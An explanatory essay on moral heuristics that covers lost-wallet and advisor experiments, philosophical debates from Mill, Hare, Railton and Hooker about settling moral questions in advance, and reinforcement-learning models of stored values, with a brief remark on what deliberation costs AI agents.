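# Moral heuristics: how people act on their values without deliberating each time, and whether AI agents could do the same

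## What moral heuristics are and what deliberation costs

A moral heuristic is a rule of thumb, habit or feeling that people use to settle a moral question with only part of the relevant information. People usually rely on such shortcuts when they keep promises, wait their turn and tell the truth. They only occasionally engage in moral deliberation, which means working out what to do in a particular case by weighing consequences, duties or the claims of those affected. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how these shortcuts work and how far to trust them.

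A stranger hands a hotel receptionist a wallet, says he found it round the corner and is in a hurry, and leaves. The wallet contains some cash, a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Many people would decide at once to write to the owner. Deliberating fully would take much longer. The receptionist would estimate what the key and the money are worth to the owner, and how much time the errand would take out of a busy shift. She would ask whether taking the wallet amounted to a promise to look after it, and whether her own needs, if she is poor, count for anything against a stranger's property. Then she would have to weigh these considerations against one another without an agreed scale for doing so.

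*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which research assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, post offices, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. Employees wrote to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those holding about $13. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried $94. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with $13 and 72% with $94. Someone who worked out her own financial advantage each time would write to owners less often as the amount rose, which is also what 299 people predicted when asked to guess the American results.

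The experiment recorded only whether an email arrived within 100 days, not how the employees reached their decisions. Separate surveys offer a clue, since respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. Such a feeling can guide someone without any calculation.

### What deliberation costs

Deliberation takes time and attention. McConnell and Savulescu (2023), in *The Balanced View of the Value of Conscience*, say that reflective moral judgement involves imagining how one or more actions would turn out, including how other people would react, and trading off values, such as honesty against benevolence or a relative's interests against a stranger's. People often face hard moral situations when they are already busy. They may also need the attention saved on one moral question to notice another. For example, a receptionist absorbed in the ethics of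 the wallet can miss the guest who is about to faint.

Deliberation also requires information. The textbook method is to list the consequences of each option, multiply each consequence's probability by its value, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, objects that this finds the best option only in "small worlds", where the chooser knows all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities. Elsewhere, the chooser has to find or guess the numbers, and guessing can make the choice worse. Gigerenzer gives the example of Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money optimally among investments but split his own retirement savings equally. In later tests, the equal split beat the optimal method, even though that method used ten years of stock data. With fifty investments, it would have needed about 500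 years of data to do better than the equal split.

This analogy is limited because an investor can look up her returns, but there is no such record of the good a kind act does. Still, in both cases, a calculation that relies on poor estimates can do worse than a crude rule that doesn't use them.

Unlike the time spent deliberating, delay burdens someone other than the person deliberating. While the receptionist deliberates, the owner is calling a locksmith. The most thorough procedure would be to gather everyone a decision affects and let them negotiate. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions as their moral standard, but they concede that such a gathering is generally infeasible.

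Another drawback of thinking a case through is that it gives a person more chances to arrive at the convenient answer. McConnell and Savulescu point to suggestive evidence of "judgement shift", in which exposure to a temptation changes what someone judges best. For example, a parent who has promised to look after the children in the morning is offered late-night drinks. He may conclude that breaking the promise is permissible this once, and regret it the next day.

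*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) provides better evidence on self-serving reasoning. It reports online experiments in which 9,323 people acted as advisors. Each advisor recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A paid $2 with probability 0.6. Product B paid $2 with probability 0.8 or 0.4, both equally likely, and the advisor saw one random draw from it as a hint. She also earned a 15-cent commission if she recommended a particular product. Every advisor learned both the hint and the commission before recommending a product, and only the order varied. When the hint and the commission favored different products, advisors who saw the hint first were more likely to recommend what was best for the client than those who learned about the commission first.

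Many advisors seem to have anticipated this. To see the hint first, which restrained them, 30% would give up money, while 41% would give up money to see the commission first. The researchers then granted the preferred order only some of the time. Among advisors who got their preferred order, those who chose to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often, when the hint and commission conflicted, than those who chose to see the hint first. The gap vanished among advisors who did not get their preferred order, so it cannot be explained simply by selfish people choosing one order and honest people choosing the other.

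These experiments show that weighing evidence can give people who are inclined to act selfishly a way to justify it. They don't show that longer deliberation makes anyone more selfish, because they varied how much room people had to interpret evidence, not how long they thought.

Refusing to think about a choice doesn't protect people from acting selfishly either. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants were given the information.

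### Fast answers and stored values

Gigerenzer defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores part of the available information and does not try to compute the best option. On the traditional account, a heuristic saves effort but loses some accuracy. He denies that this is always true, and one of his counterexamples is splitting investments equally.

Psychologists usually place heuristics within dual-process theory, the view that judgement comes from both fast, effortless processes and slow, effortful ones. Güss and Powell (2026) count it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. De Neys (2023) notes in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that an educated adult can tell you in a split second what half of $100 is, or whether a toddler may drink beer, while other problems take much more effort.

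The moral version of the theory developed around dilemmas in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. Researchers call a judgement deontological if the participant refuses to break the moral rule, and utilitarian if the participant breaks it for the better total outcome. A well-known hypothesis ties deontological judgements to intuition and utilitarian ones to deliberation. De Neys reviewed the evidence and found no solid support for tying either judgement to only one kind of thinking. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that seeing that five is more than one takes no effort, so any effort these dilemmas require more likely goes into weighing competing moral rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reported on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity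 to consequences. Moral heuristics therefore shouldn't be equated with deontological answers, since people can reach either verdict quickly or slowly.

A quick answer often comes from earlier experience or thought. McConnell and Savulescu imagine a lonely young man who drifts into an online group and then discovers that its members are white supremacists. They invite him to meet in person. He took anti-racist values to heart long ago, and he feels enough guilt and shame at the prospect to decline without serious thought. McConnell and Savulescu suggest that if he had deliberated, he might have been lonely enough to persuade himself that going was fine.

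His opposition to racism is a compiled value, meaning one he has stored as a ready response and can act on without working it out again. The term comes from programming, where a programmer compiles a program once and can then run it many times without translating it again. Levine and colleagues use a similar term, "cached", for three kinds of stored result: precedents from earlier cases, weights for different people's welfare, and rules about what to do. Researchers who study learning draw a related distinction between choosing an action by its stored value (model-free control) and choosing it by predicting its outcomes (model-based control).

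Storage is worthwhile because it amortises deliberation, spreading the effort of thinking once over many later decisions. Suppose a woman receives frequent appeals for money and spends five minutes agonising over each. One evening she spends an hour settling on a policy, which then takes two seconds to apply. By the thirteenth appeal after that, she has saved more than the hour she spent. From then on, her per-decision cost, the time and attention her values take up each time she acts, is close to nothing.

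The arithmetic holds only if the thirteenth appeal resembles the ones she had in mind that evening. Stored responses tend to fail when circumstances differ from those in which they formed, a weakness known as brittleness. For example, a driver on narrow streets may learn to stop and wave pedestrians across out of kindness. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the same wave can send someone into the path of a car the driver has not seen. He wanted the pedestrian to be safe, so this is a misfire, a case where the heuristic gives an answer he would reject if he fully applied his own values.

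### Rules, habits and emotional reactions

The word "heuristic" covers explicit rules, habits and emotional reactions, which are easily confused. A person can state an explicit rule, such as "return what belongs to someone else". She can also teach it to a new colleague, apply it to an unfamiliar object, and argue about its exceptions. Using it still takes a little thought, because she has to notice that the rule applies.

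A habit doesn't need such a statement. A receptionist who has logged lost property every day for ten years reaches for the book as soon as an umbrella lands on the counter. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* describes something similar in moral judgement, where people with enough practice sort familiar cases so automatically that their categories look like fixed features of the world. But habits probably depend more on the setting. The same receptionist may have no ready response to an umbrella on a foreign beach.

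Emotional reactions work by attraction and aversion. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* summarises research on "affect heuristics", in which people attach good or bad feelings to objects, events and possible outcomes, and rely on those feelings as cues when time or mental resources are short. Unlike simple rules, these feelings come in degrees.

A flat rule about lost property would give the same answer for a full wallet as for an empty one, but both the return rate and the sense that keeping the wallet was stealing rose with the amount of money inside. Among wallets with the same amount of money, leaving out the key lowered reporting by 9.2 percentage points but made no reliable difference to how much keeping the wallet felt like stealing. Cohn and colleagues attribute the key's effect to concern for the owner, the only person who can use it.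 So people seem to have at least two motives, and a flat rule is at best part of the explanation.

A person's feelings can also conflict with the rules they accept. McConnell and Savulescu discuss an example from the philosopher Carolyn McLeod, in which a wife rejects the idea that wives owe their husbands a cooked dinner but still feels guilty when she doesn't cook one. The guilt may last for months or years after she has changed her mind.

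### Two tests for a shortcut

A moral shortcut can be judged by how much deliberation it saves and how often it departs from what the person's own values would favour after reflection. A choice is value-consistent if she would still endorse it after full deliberation by her own values, whatever an outsider thinks of it.

The effort a moral heuristic saves is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can time an answer, see how much worse someone does on a second task while deciding, or count a machine's computations. The main mistake to avoid is leaving out the effort of acquiring the heuristic.

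Departures are much harder, because there is usually nothing to check the answer against. De Neys describes a factual case that can be checked, in which people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. One tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the other holds a hundred, nine of them red. Many people choose the larger tray because it has more red marbles. Simple division shows that they are wrong (9% against 10%), but it can't settle a moral question such as what to do with a wallet.

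One option is to borrow a standard from moral theory. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* observes that researchers sometimes measure moral judgements against utilitarianism, so every deviation has to count as a bias or a heuristic. It gives the example of people who would rather have a car with no airbag than one whose airbag will save many lives but accidentally kill a few, apparently because an airbag that kills seems like a betrayal. Whether they are making a mistake depends on whether betrayal matters in its own right, and what counts as a moral error is itself disputed.

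Using the person's own values avoids that problem, but no one can observe what she would endorse after ideal reflection. A researcher can ask her to think again, but her second answer comes from actual, not ideal, reflection. That leaves room for temptation and convenient interpretation, so the second answer may be further from her values than the first. Her confidence is only a rough guide. According to McConnell and Savulescu, people tend to be underconfident in well-justified moral judgements and overconfident in poorly justified ones.

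Organ donation provides about as direct a measure as one can expect of how well a heuristic matches people's values. Gigerenzer argues that most people follow the heuristic "If there is a default, do nothing about it." In one survey, 69% of Danes were willing to donate their organs after death, but only about 4% were potential donors, because Danish law required them to opt in. In Sweden, where people were donors unless they opted out, 81% were willing and about 86% were potential donors. Following the default therefore roughly matched what people said they wanted in Sweden, but produced far fewer potential donors than were willing in Denmark. However, this comparison relies on survey answers, which commit respondents to nothing and may involve very little reflection.

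One rare error can outweigh years of saved effort, so counting how often a heuristic errs is not enough to judge it. Levine and colleagues therefore propose choosing among decision methods by expected benefit minus the cost of using the method. They call this approach resource-rational because it makes the best use of limited time, information and computation.

Artificial agents face similar limits. A system that reasons over written guidelines before each response uses extra computation, and checking a stored rule is likely to take less computation than evaluating all the consequences. An AI agent that checked every act against complicated values might therefore be slower than one with a simple goal, which would put it at a disadvantage if the two competed.

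## Philosophical arguments for settling moral questions in advance

Utilitarians hold that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness. Nineteenth-century critics objected that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how each option would affect everyone's happiness. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people had already worked most of this out. Later philosophers have mostly refined or attacked this reply.

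### Mill's almanac

A nautical almanac is a book of tables showing where the sun, moon, planets and main stars will be on each day of the year. A navigator measures how high a star stands above the horizon and uses the tables to find the ship's position. Sailors can't wait to calculate the almanac at sea, so they take it with them ready calculated, and nobody concludes that navigation isn't based on astronomy. Mill thought that people likewise set out in life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. His argument has five steps:

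1. People learn from experience what different kinds of action usually lead to, for example that murder and theft make people unhappy.
2. They have had the whole of human history in which to learn this.
3. They turn what they learn into rules, teach the rules to children, and back them up with law and public opinion.
4. Someone who has to act at once can therefore apply a rule without repeating the calculation behind it.
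5. She can do so and still treat happiness as the final aim, just as a traveller can follow signposts without forgetting her destination.

Mill added that every moral system needs such intermediate rules. He pointed out that Christians can live by their religion without rereading the Bible before each decision.

On Mill's account, each generation reuses moral thinking done by earlier ones. The woman who spent an evening settling her policy on charity appeals did her own thinking, but Mill's sailor relies on other people's calculations and may not know how they were made. This hardly matters with an almanac, since sailors soon find out if a table is wrong, but a bad moral rule can last for centuries, especially if the people it harms have no say in what children learn.

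Mill accepted that inherited moral rules could be bad. He denied that they had divine authority and thought philosophers could easily improve on them in many areas. So his argument supports having some rules ready in advance, but it doesn't show that the rules people have are good. It works best for rules like the one against murder, where anyone can see the effects of breaking it.

Mill thought people should return to the first principle only when the rules conflict. Critics said that a utilitarian under temptation would always find some benefit in breaking a rule. Mill answered that every creed that recognises conflicting considerations gives people the same excuses. That is a fair defence of utilitarianism, but the excuses are still a problem, even for people who aren't following any particular moral theory, such as the advisors who paid to see their commission before the evidence.

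### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

A century later, critics were still arguing that utilitarianism fails because people can't apply it in practice. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A loaf is done when the inside has set, but a baker goes by the timer because cutting every loaf open would ruin the batch. Similarly, act-utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences, but they can consistently advise people not to calculate those consequences.

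Nearly all consequentialists, the wider group of philosophers who base morality on good outcomes, give this advice. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) points out that even when someone can get the information for a calculation, getting it may not be worth the effort. He imagines choosing between two inexpensive bicycles for his commute. If he spends months on research and walks in the meantime, which takes an extra 45 minutes each working day, he loses more than the better bicycle could gain him.

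Hooker also gives a reason for firm rules that doesn't depend on saving effort. Suppose everyone decided each case by calculating the overall good, and everyone knew that other people's calculations were biased towards themselves. Nobody could then rely on a promise, and people would have to spend much of their time and money protecting themselves. Philosophers disagree about how far trust would break down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* cites three who think it would and two who think it would not. If Hooker is right, a firm rule could be worth having even for someone who could deliberate instantly, because other people need to know in advance what she will do.

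Separating the standard from the procedure has the awkward result that someone can follow the best procedure and still act wrongly. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagines a man who sees someone drowning near Berchtesgaden in 1938, dives in without thinking and saves Adolf Hitler. Smart says the rescue was wrong but he would praise the rescuer, since the impulse to save drowning people generally does good. Hooker finds this treatment of praise and blame very counterintuitive. If blame depends only on whether blaming does good, people could deserve blame for following the procedure that the theory recommends.

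Still, Smart's example shows that one bad result isn't enough reason to reject a heuristic. The rescuer would presumably have left Hitler in the water if he had known who the drowning man was, but few people would want him to hesitate the next time he sees someone drowning.

Hooker gives an example in which rare errors outweigh a good record. Two procedures each lead to 1,000 acts. The first finds the best act 990 times and causes ten disasters, while the second never finds the best act but always comes close. If a near miss loses one unit of value and a disaster loses 1,000, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second loses 1,000.

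### Hare's archangel and prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed these ideas into a theory of two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people apply simple principles they learned growing up, such as "don't lie", and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best overall, giving equal weight to everyone's preferences. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, explained that Hare wanted critical thinking to use no moral intuitions at all. Hare thought that the rules of critical thinking followed from the logic of moral words such as "ought", and that they led to utilitarianism.

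Hare used two imaginary figures to show why people need both levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and intelligence and no moral weakness, so he can work out the best act on the spot and has no use for principles. The prole can't think critically at all and has to take his principles from other people. Hare thought that everyone is partly like each of them, to a degree that varies by person and occasion.

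People need firm principles because, unlike the archangel, they are often short of time or knowledge, and they deceive themselves. Smart describes an unhappily married man who is considering divorce. He will probably exaggerate his unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the right utilitarian answer if he doesn't reason as a utilitarian. Self-deception is also why the principles have to be firm. If he gave up a principle whenever he found a good argument against it, it wouldn't help him when he badly wanted to find such an argument.

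But even firm principles need exceptions, so people need a way to move from a quick, stored response to more demanding deliberation, which is called escalation. As *Two-level utilitarianism* explains, Hare called for critical thinking when principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that they may not fit it. He also thought people should use it to choose which principles to teach. However, people must judge for themselves whether a case is unusual, even though they can't trust their own calculations, and someone under temptation easily believes that her case is special.

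McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that people often have no ready-made rule at all, so they would have to think critically very often. How much this matters depends on how often deliberation is needed. In the charity example, the policy took two seconds to apply and deliberation took five minutes. If one case in a hundred needs deliberation, the average decision takes five seconds. If one in five does, the average is just over a minute, which still saves most of the time. But the person would also be exposed to self-deception in a fifth of her decisions, which Hare wanted firm principles to prevent.

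Bernard Williams, a well-known critic of utilitarianism, doubted that anyone could live at both levels. An honest person sees lying as something to avoid for its own sake, but when she thinks critically, she has to regard this attitude as a device for producing good results. Williams argued that she can't keep the two views apart, because her honesty is part of how she sees the world, even when she theorises. Her honesty might also weaken if she came to see it as a device.

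Hare did think these attitudes had to be genuine. The British Academy's memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes him as writing that people can't have mutual love and affection without the right dispositions. That explains why a utilitarian would want such dispositions, but not how she could keep them while believing their value lies in their results.

### Railton's counterfactual condition

Railton (1984) tried to answer this in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead the life that does the most good but isn't committed to making decisions by calculating how much good they would do. He has whatever habits, loyalties and affections best serve that aim. He usually acts for reasons other than doing what is right, but his motives meet a counterfactual condition: he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way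 of life was morally indefensible.

Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach tells the player to concentrate on the game itself, and he gradually comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and plays better. He would have given up the experiment if his game had got worse. He isn't deceiving himself, because he never had to hide from himself that he wants to win.

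In Railton's example, Juan does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He also accepts that he can't always put his family first. His love is a compiled value that he can defend when asked, though the defence isn't what moves him day to day.

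Railton's account also addresses an old puzzle about how long to deliberate. Before deliberating, someone could ask how much time to spend on it, and before that how much time to spend on that question, and so on without end. Railton answers that people have standing dispositions, themselves heuristics, to give a decision more or less time according to how important and predictable it seems.

Railton admits that someone who has trained himself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. He thinks it may still be right to develop this disposition, because without it the person would do the right thing in emergencies even less often. Nobody can train himself to react quickly in exactly the cases where speed is best, and each refinement of the disposition has its own drawbacks.

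Williams thought consequentialism would have a serious problem if people had to stop thinking in its terms across large parts of their lives. Railton replies by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics, which isn't based on consequences. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but the threat wouldn't make consequentialism false as a standard of right and wrong.

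Williams's best-known example is harder to answer. A man can save only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he reflects that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had what Williams calls "one thought too many". *The Alienation Objection* presents Railton's account as one of two main utilitarian replies. On this account, the man can act out of love without having the thought. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that the problem lies in the disposition that governs the relationship. On their view, someone who would end a friendship if it stopped serving the overall good is a different kind of friend, even if he never thinks about it.

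Railton's partial answer is that nearly all commitments are conditional. People drift away from friends who move abroad, and some would leave a partner who turned out to be cruel, but this doesn't make their affection false. He challenges critics to show that the particular conditions on Juan's love would destroy his marriage. This reply seems reasonable for Juan, whose love would survive anything short of a serious moral objection, but it is less convincing for someone who would leave as soon as he could do slightly more good elsewhere.

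Juan will change only if he notices that something is wrong, but the condition includes no method for noticing. Railton says only that a person can try to meet it. If Juan never reviews his life, his values take no effort to maintain, but they can go wrong for years without his finding out.

### What it costs to teach a moral code

Hare and Railton both judge acts by their consequences and treat rules or dispositions as a means to good outcomes. Rule-consequentialists give rules a larger role. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker argued that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if people in general internalised them. An internalised rule shapes a person's motives and habits, which memorising it alone does not ensure.

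Internalising a rule takes effort from both teachers and learners. The effort grows with the number of rules, their complexity, and how far they go against people's natural inclinations. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a simple Code A produces benefits of *n* once people have accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding Code B produces *n* + 5. Getting people to internalise the codes uses up 1 unit of benefit for A and 7 for B. The net benefit is therefore *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so the simpler code is better even though it gives worse results once people have learned it.

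Hooker concludes that the best code is fairly short. It forbids attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying, and it requires people to take special care of their children and friends and to do some good for others. It also has a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the rest. But the figures for Codes A and B are invented, and Hooker doesn't measure how much time and effort it takes to teach a real code. The conclusion also depends on who is learning the code, since the best code for people who could easily learn complicated rules would probably be more complicated.

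Rule-consequentialists usually imagine teaching a moral code to children who don't have one yet, so they leave out the difficulty of unlearning an old code. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a society that had taught everyone that women should be subservient to men could count the difficulty of giving up that belief as a reason to keep it. So a rule isn't justified just because people already have it and find it easy to use. Existing morality matters mainly when two codes are equally promising. Rule-consequentialists may then prefer the more familiar one, because large changes tend to have unexpected effects, most of them apparently bad.

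Critics long argued that rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism. Whenever stealing would do more good than not stealing, a rule with an exception for that case seems better than a rule without one. After enough exceptions, the code would require exactly what act-consequentialism requires. Hooker replies that people would struggle to learn and internalise a rule with hundreds of exceptions, and would be tempted to think that one applied whenever they wanted something. Their neighbours would also feel less safe.

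### Rule worship

Smart called it superstitious "rule-worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. He changed Mill's example so that the planets occasionally behave irregularly and the almanac is right only 99% of the time. Sailors in a hurry would still use it. But Smart thought it would be absurd for a navigator to go by the almanac if she had time to calculate her position directly and was sure of the result.

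Whether she should overrule the almanac depends largely on how reliable her own calculations are. Suppose that the almanac is right in 99% of cases and she is right in 95%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that each case has only two possible answers. In 10,000 cases, the almanac will be wrong 100 times, and she will correct it in 95 of them. She will also contradict it 495 times when it is right. When they disagree, the almanac is therefore right about 84% of the time, and she should overrule it only if she makes mistakes less often than it does. Smart accepts that someone who is likely to make slips, or to favour himself, may do better to follow the rule. His objection therefore applies fully only to people who calculate very reliably, like Hare's archangel.

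Smart's other example removes some of these doubts. A man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do far more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's trust. Smart thinks the man ought to give the money to the hospital, but admits that he himself would probably keep the promise out of habit.

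Hooker can allow the man to break his promise only if keeping it would lead to a disaster. With this exception, Hooker's theory doesn't require people to obey the rules whatever happens, but it still forbids them to lie or steal for a slightly better result. But it isn't clear what counts as a disaster. If patients will die without the money, perhaps he should break the promise, but if the hospital would only get a better waiting room, he probably shouldn't. People still have to judge the cases in between, and they can deceive themselves about those too.

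This dispute rests on a disagreement about how far to trust ordinary moral convictions. Hooker argues that rule-consequentialism fits people's considered moral beliefs better than any rival theory and also explains them. He doesn't start from the idea that people must always do the most good. Smart thinks ordinary moral beliefs are partly superstitious, confused or bad, and that philosophers shouldn't defer to them. If he is right, a theory that fits those beliefs well may just repeat their mistakes. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, which he later wrote with Williams, Smart suggested that some deontological principles rest on rule worship too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has since asked whether deontology is itself a heuristic.

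### Moral knowledge that doesn't fit into rules

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell denied that people can put what they know about morality into rules, even roughly, as everyone discussed so far has assumed. He argued that nobody could write down what a kind person knows as rules that others could apply mechanically. However careful the rules were, following them to the letter would sometimes strike her as wrong. On his view, she sees what a situation requires rather than working it out from a principle.

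Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and argues that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and have no weight in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if the borrower discovers that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks she no longer has any reason to return it to him. On a more traditional view, her duty to the friend still counts for something, but the library's claim outweighs it.

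A defender of moral heuristics can accept much of McDowell and Dancy's case against the idea that rules capture the whole of morality, because a shortcut only has to work well enough, often enough. "Return what you borrow" is an excellent rule even if a borrowed book that turns out to be stolen is an exception. Their arguments do show that longer rules will still be brittle, so someone has to notice when a case is different.

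Aristotle said that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue to practical skills such as playing the piano and contrasts these with routine. Someone who drives the same way to work each day may hardly notice what she is doing. An expert pianist also plays without working out each note, but she keeps responding to the music and can go on improving. On this Aristotelian view, a virtue is a stored response, but not a list of rules. Some researchers have modelled this idea as a learned policy for choosing actions.

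The training may still start with rules. Paulson argues in *Internalizing rules* that a learner internalises a rule by simulating a teacher's instructions. She has finished when she no longer needs the instructions and the rule has changed how she perceives the situations it applies to. A new receptionist might start with the rule of contacting the owner of any lost wallet at the address inside. After some years, if a frightened guest loses a wallet and the cards in it don't match the name she checked in under, the receptionist might sense that something is wrong and wait for the guest to come down rather than telephone the guest's home.

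The comparison with skill also has weaknesses. A pianist hears a wrong note immediately, whereas the receptionist may never learn what her phone call led to. Other people also find it harder to predict someone who relies on trained perception than someone who keeps to a known rule, so the receptionist may lose some of the trust that Hooker values. And training can make people fluent in bad values. A man who grew up believing that women should obey their husbands may see insolence when his wife disagrees with him, as quickly and surely as a kind person sees that someone needs help.

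## How a stored value can replace a calculation

Mill's sailors carried their answers in printed tables. The theory of reinforcement learning, which describes how animals, people and machines learn from reward and punishment, explains more exactly what a person might store in memory instead. It uses the earlier distinction between model-based control, which relies on predicted outcomes, and model-free control, which relies on stored values.

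### Two ways to choose an action

Suppose a small girl wants a toy that another child is holding. Model-based control would take her through four steps:

1. She lists what she could do, such as hit him, ask him or wait.
2. She predicts what each action would lead to. If she hits him, he will drop the toy and cry, and a teacher will come.
3. She does the same for whatever she could do next in each of those situations, as far ahead as she cares to look.
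4. She adds up the value of everything she expects along each path and takes the first step of the best one.

The "model" is her picture of what leads to what. If she learns that the teacher has gone home, her predictions change at once, and her choice may change too. But the number of paths grows quickly. With three options at every step, there are nine paths after two steps, 243 after five and 59,049 after ten. Crockett (2013) warns in *Models of morality* that such a search can become intractable when the tree of possibilities has many branches.

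Model-free control involves no prediction of consequences. The girl has one stored number for each action in a given kind of situation, and she picks the action with the highest number. The numbers come from a simple rule, which she applies each time she acts:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action *a*, and *r* is the reward or punishment that just followed it. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what she expected based on the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error she adds to the stored value each time.

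Say that hitting has won her a few toys, so its value stands at +2. Now adults start telling her off every time, which makes the whole experience worth −8. With a learning rate of 0.2 (all these figures are invented), the value changes like this:

| Time she hits | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −8 | −1.6 |
| 3 | −1.6 | −6.4 | −2.9 |
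| 4 | −2.9 | −5.1 | −3.9 |

After she has been told off ten times, the value is about −6.9. By then, hitting seems bad to her without her having to think of the teacher or remember any particular occasion.

A related method, temporal difference learning, deals with consequences that arrive late. It counts the stored value of the next action as part of the reward for the current one. If the girl raises her fist and then hits, the stored value of hitting, −6.9, lowers the value of raising her fist from 0 to about −1.4 on the first occasion, even though nobody has ever told her off for raising it.

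### Why stored values outlive their reasons

The number reflects that hitting went badly but not why, so it doesn't change just because the reason disappears. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments* (Ayars, 2016) describes the standard demonstration, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Rats with a brain lesion that stopped model-based control from guiding them kept pressing after they had eaten their fill. They no longer wanted the food, but pressing had kept its value.

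The same thing could happen to the girl if she later joins a boxing club. Her opponents have agreed to the fight, everyone wears a headguard, and a good punch earns praise worth +3. With model-based control, she would adjust as soon as someone explained the rules. The stored value would start at −6.9 and, at the same learning rate, would take six punches to rise above zero.

Her stored value may never be corrected, because the update rule applies only after she acts. If her dislike of hitting keeps her out of the ring, the value doesn't change. A mistaken aversion can therefore last indefinitely. A mistaken attraction is easier to correct because the person keeps acting and getting results, but only if the bad results reach her. Someone who parks across a dropped kerb saves a minute each time and is never there when the wheelchair user arrives, so none of the harm is counted in *r*, however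 much she cares about disabled people.

Stored values do take some account of context. Crockett's examples are pushing a door, which usually turns out well, and pushing a person, which doesn't. So the boxer might treat the ring as a new situation and learn the values of actions there from scratch. A lot depends on how she sorts situations. If she sorts them too coarsely, she will bring her aversion to hitting from the playground into the ring. If she sorts them too finely, she will have no ready aversion to hitting someone in a car park, because she learned hers in a nursery. This is one reason stored responses are brittle, and more practice in the old settings won't fix it.

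Crockett describes a possible remedy from computer science, a class of algorithms called Dyna, in which the model-based system runs imaginary trials and the results go into the same update rule as real ones. Six imagined rounds could then raise the stored value as much as six real ones, so the boxer would arrive at her first fight with a value already above zero. If people learn in this way, thinking something over at leisure can change how they react later, when they are in a hurry. Crockett suggests this could help moral reactions adapt to changed circumstances, but doesn't cite a moral case in which it has happened.

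### Rules, outcomes and the footbridge

In 2013, Crockett and the psychologist Fiery Cushman each used this distinction to explain why people can feel a conflict between following moral rules and producing good outcomes. They started from two dilemmas. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, she can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch. According to Ayars, about 90% reject pushing the man, though one study found a lower figure.

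Earlier theorists had explained the difference as a contest between emotion and reason. Cushman thought this was too crude, because people don't just calculate that five is more than one but also want the five to live, so both sides of the conflict involve feeling. On his account, model-based control values outcomes and favours saving the five in both cases, while model-free control values actions by their past results. People have learned from the playground and from films that pushing someone ends badly, but they have learned nothing similar about flipping switches. So a stored value opposes the predicted outcome only in the footbridge case.

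Ayars reports two main pieces of evidence for this. Cushman and his colleagues asked people to imitate violence harmlessly, such as by pointing a fake gun at the experimenter or smacking a baby doll on a table. The participants knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion. They reacted more strongly to doing these things than to watching them, which suggests they weren't just picturing the usual result. In later research, people rated how much they would mind various experiences. Those who disliked harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, were more likely to give deontological answers to dilemmas. Dislike of bad outcomes, such as seeing a footballer break his leg, did not predict their answers.

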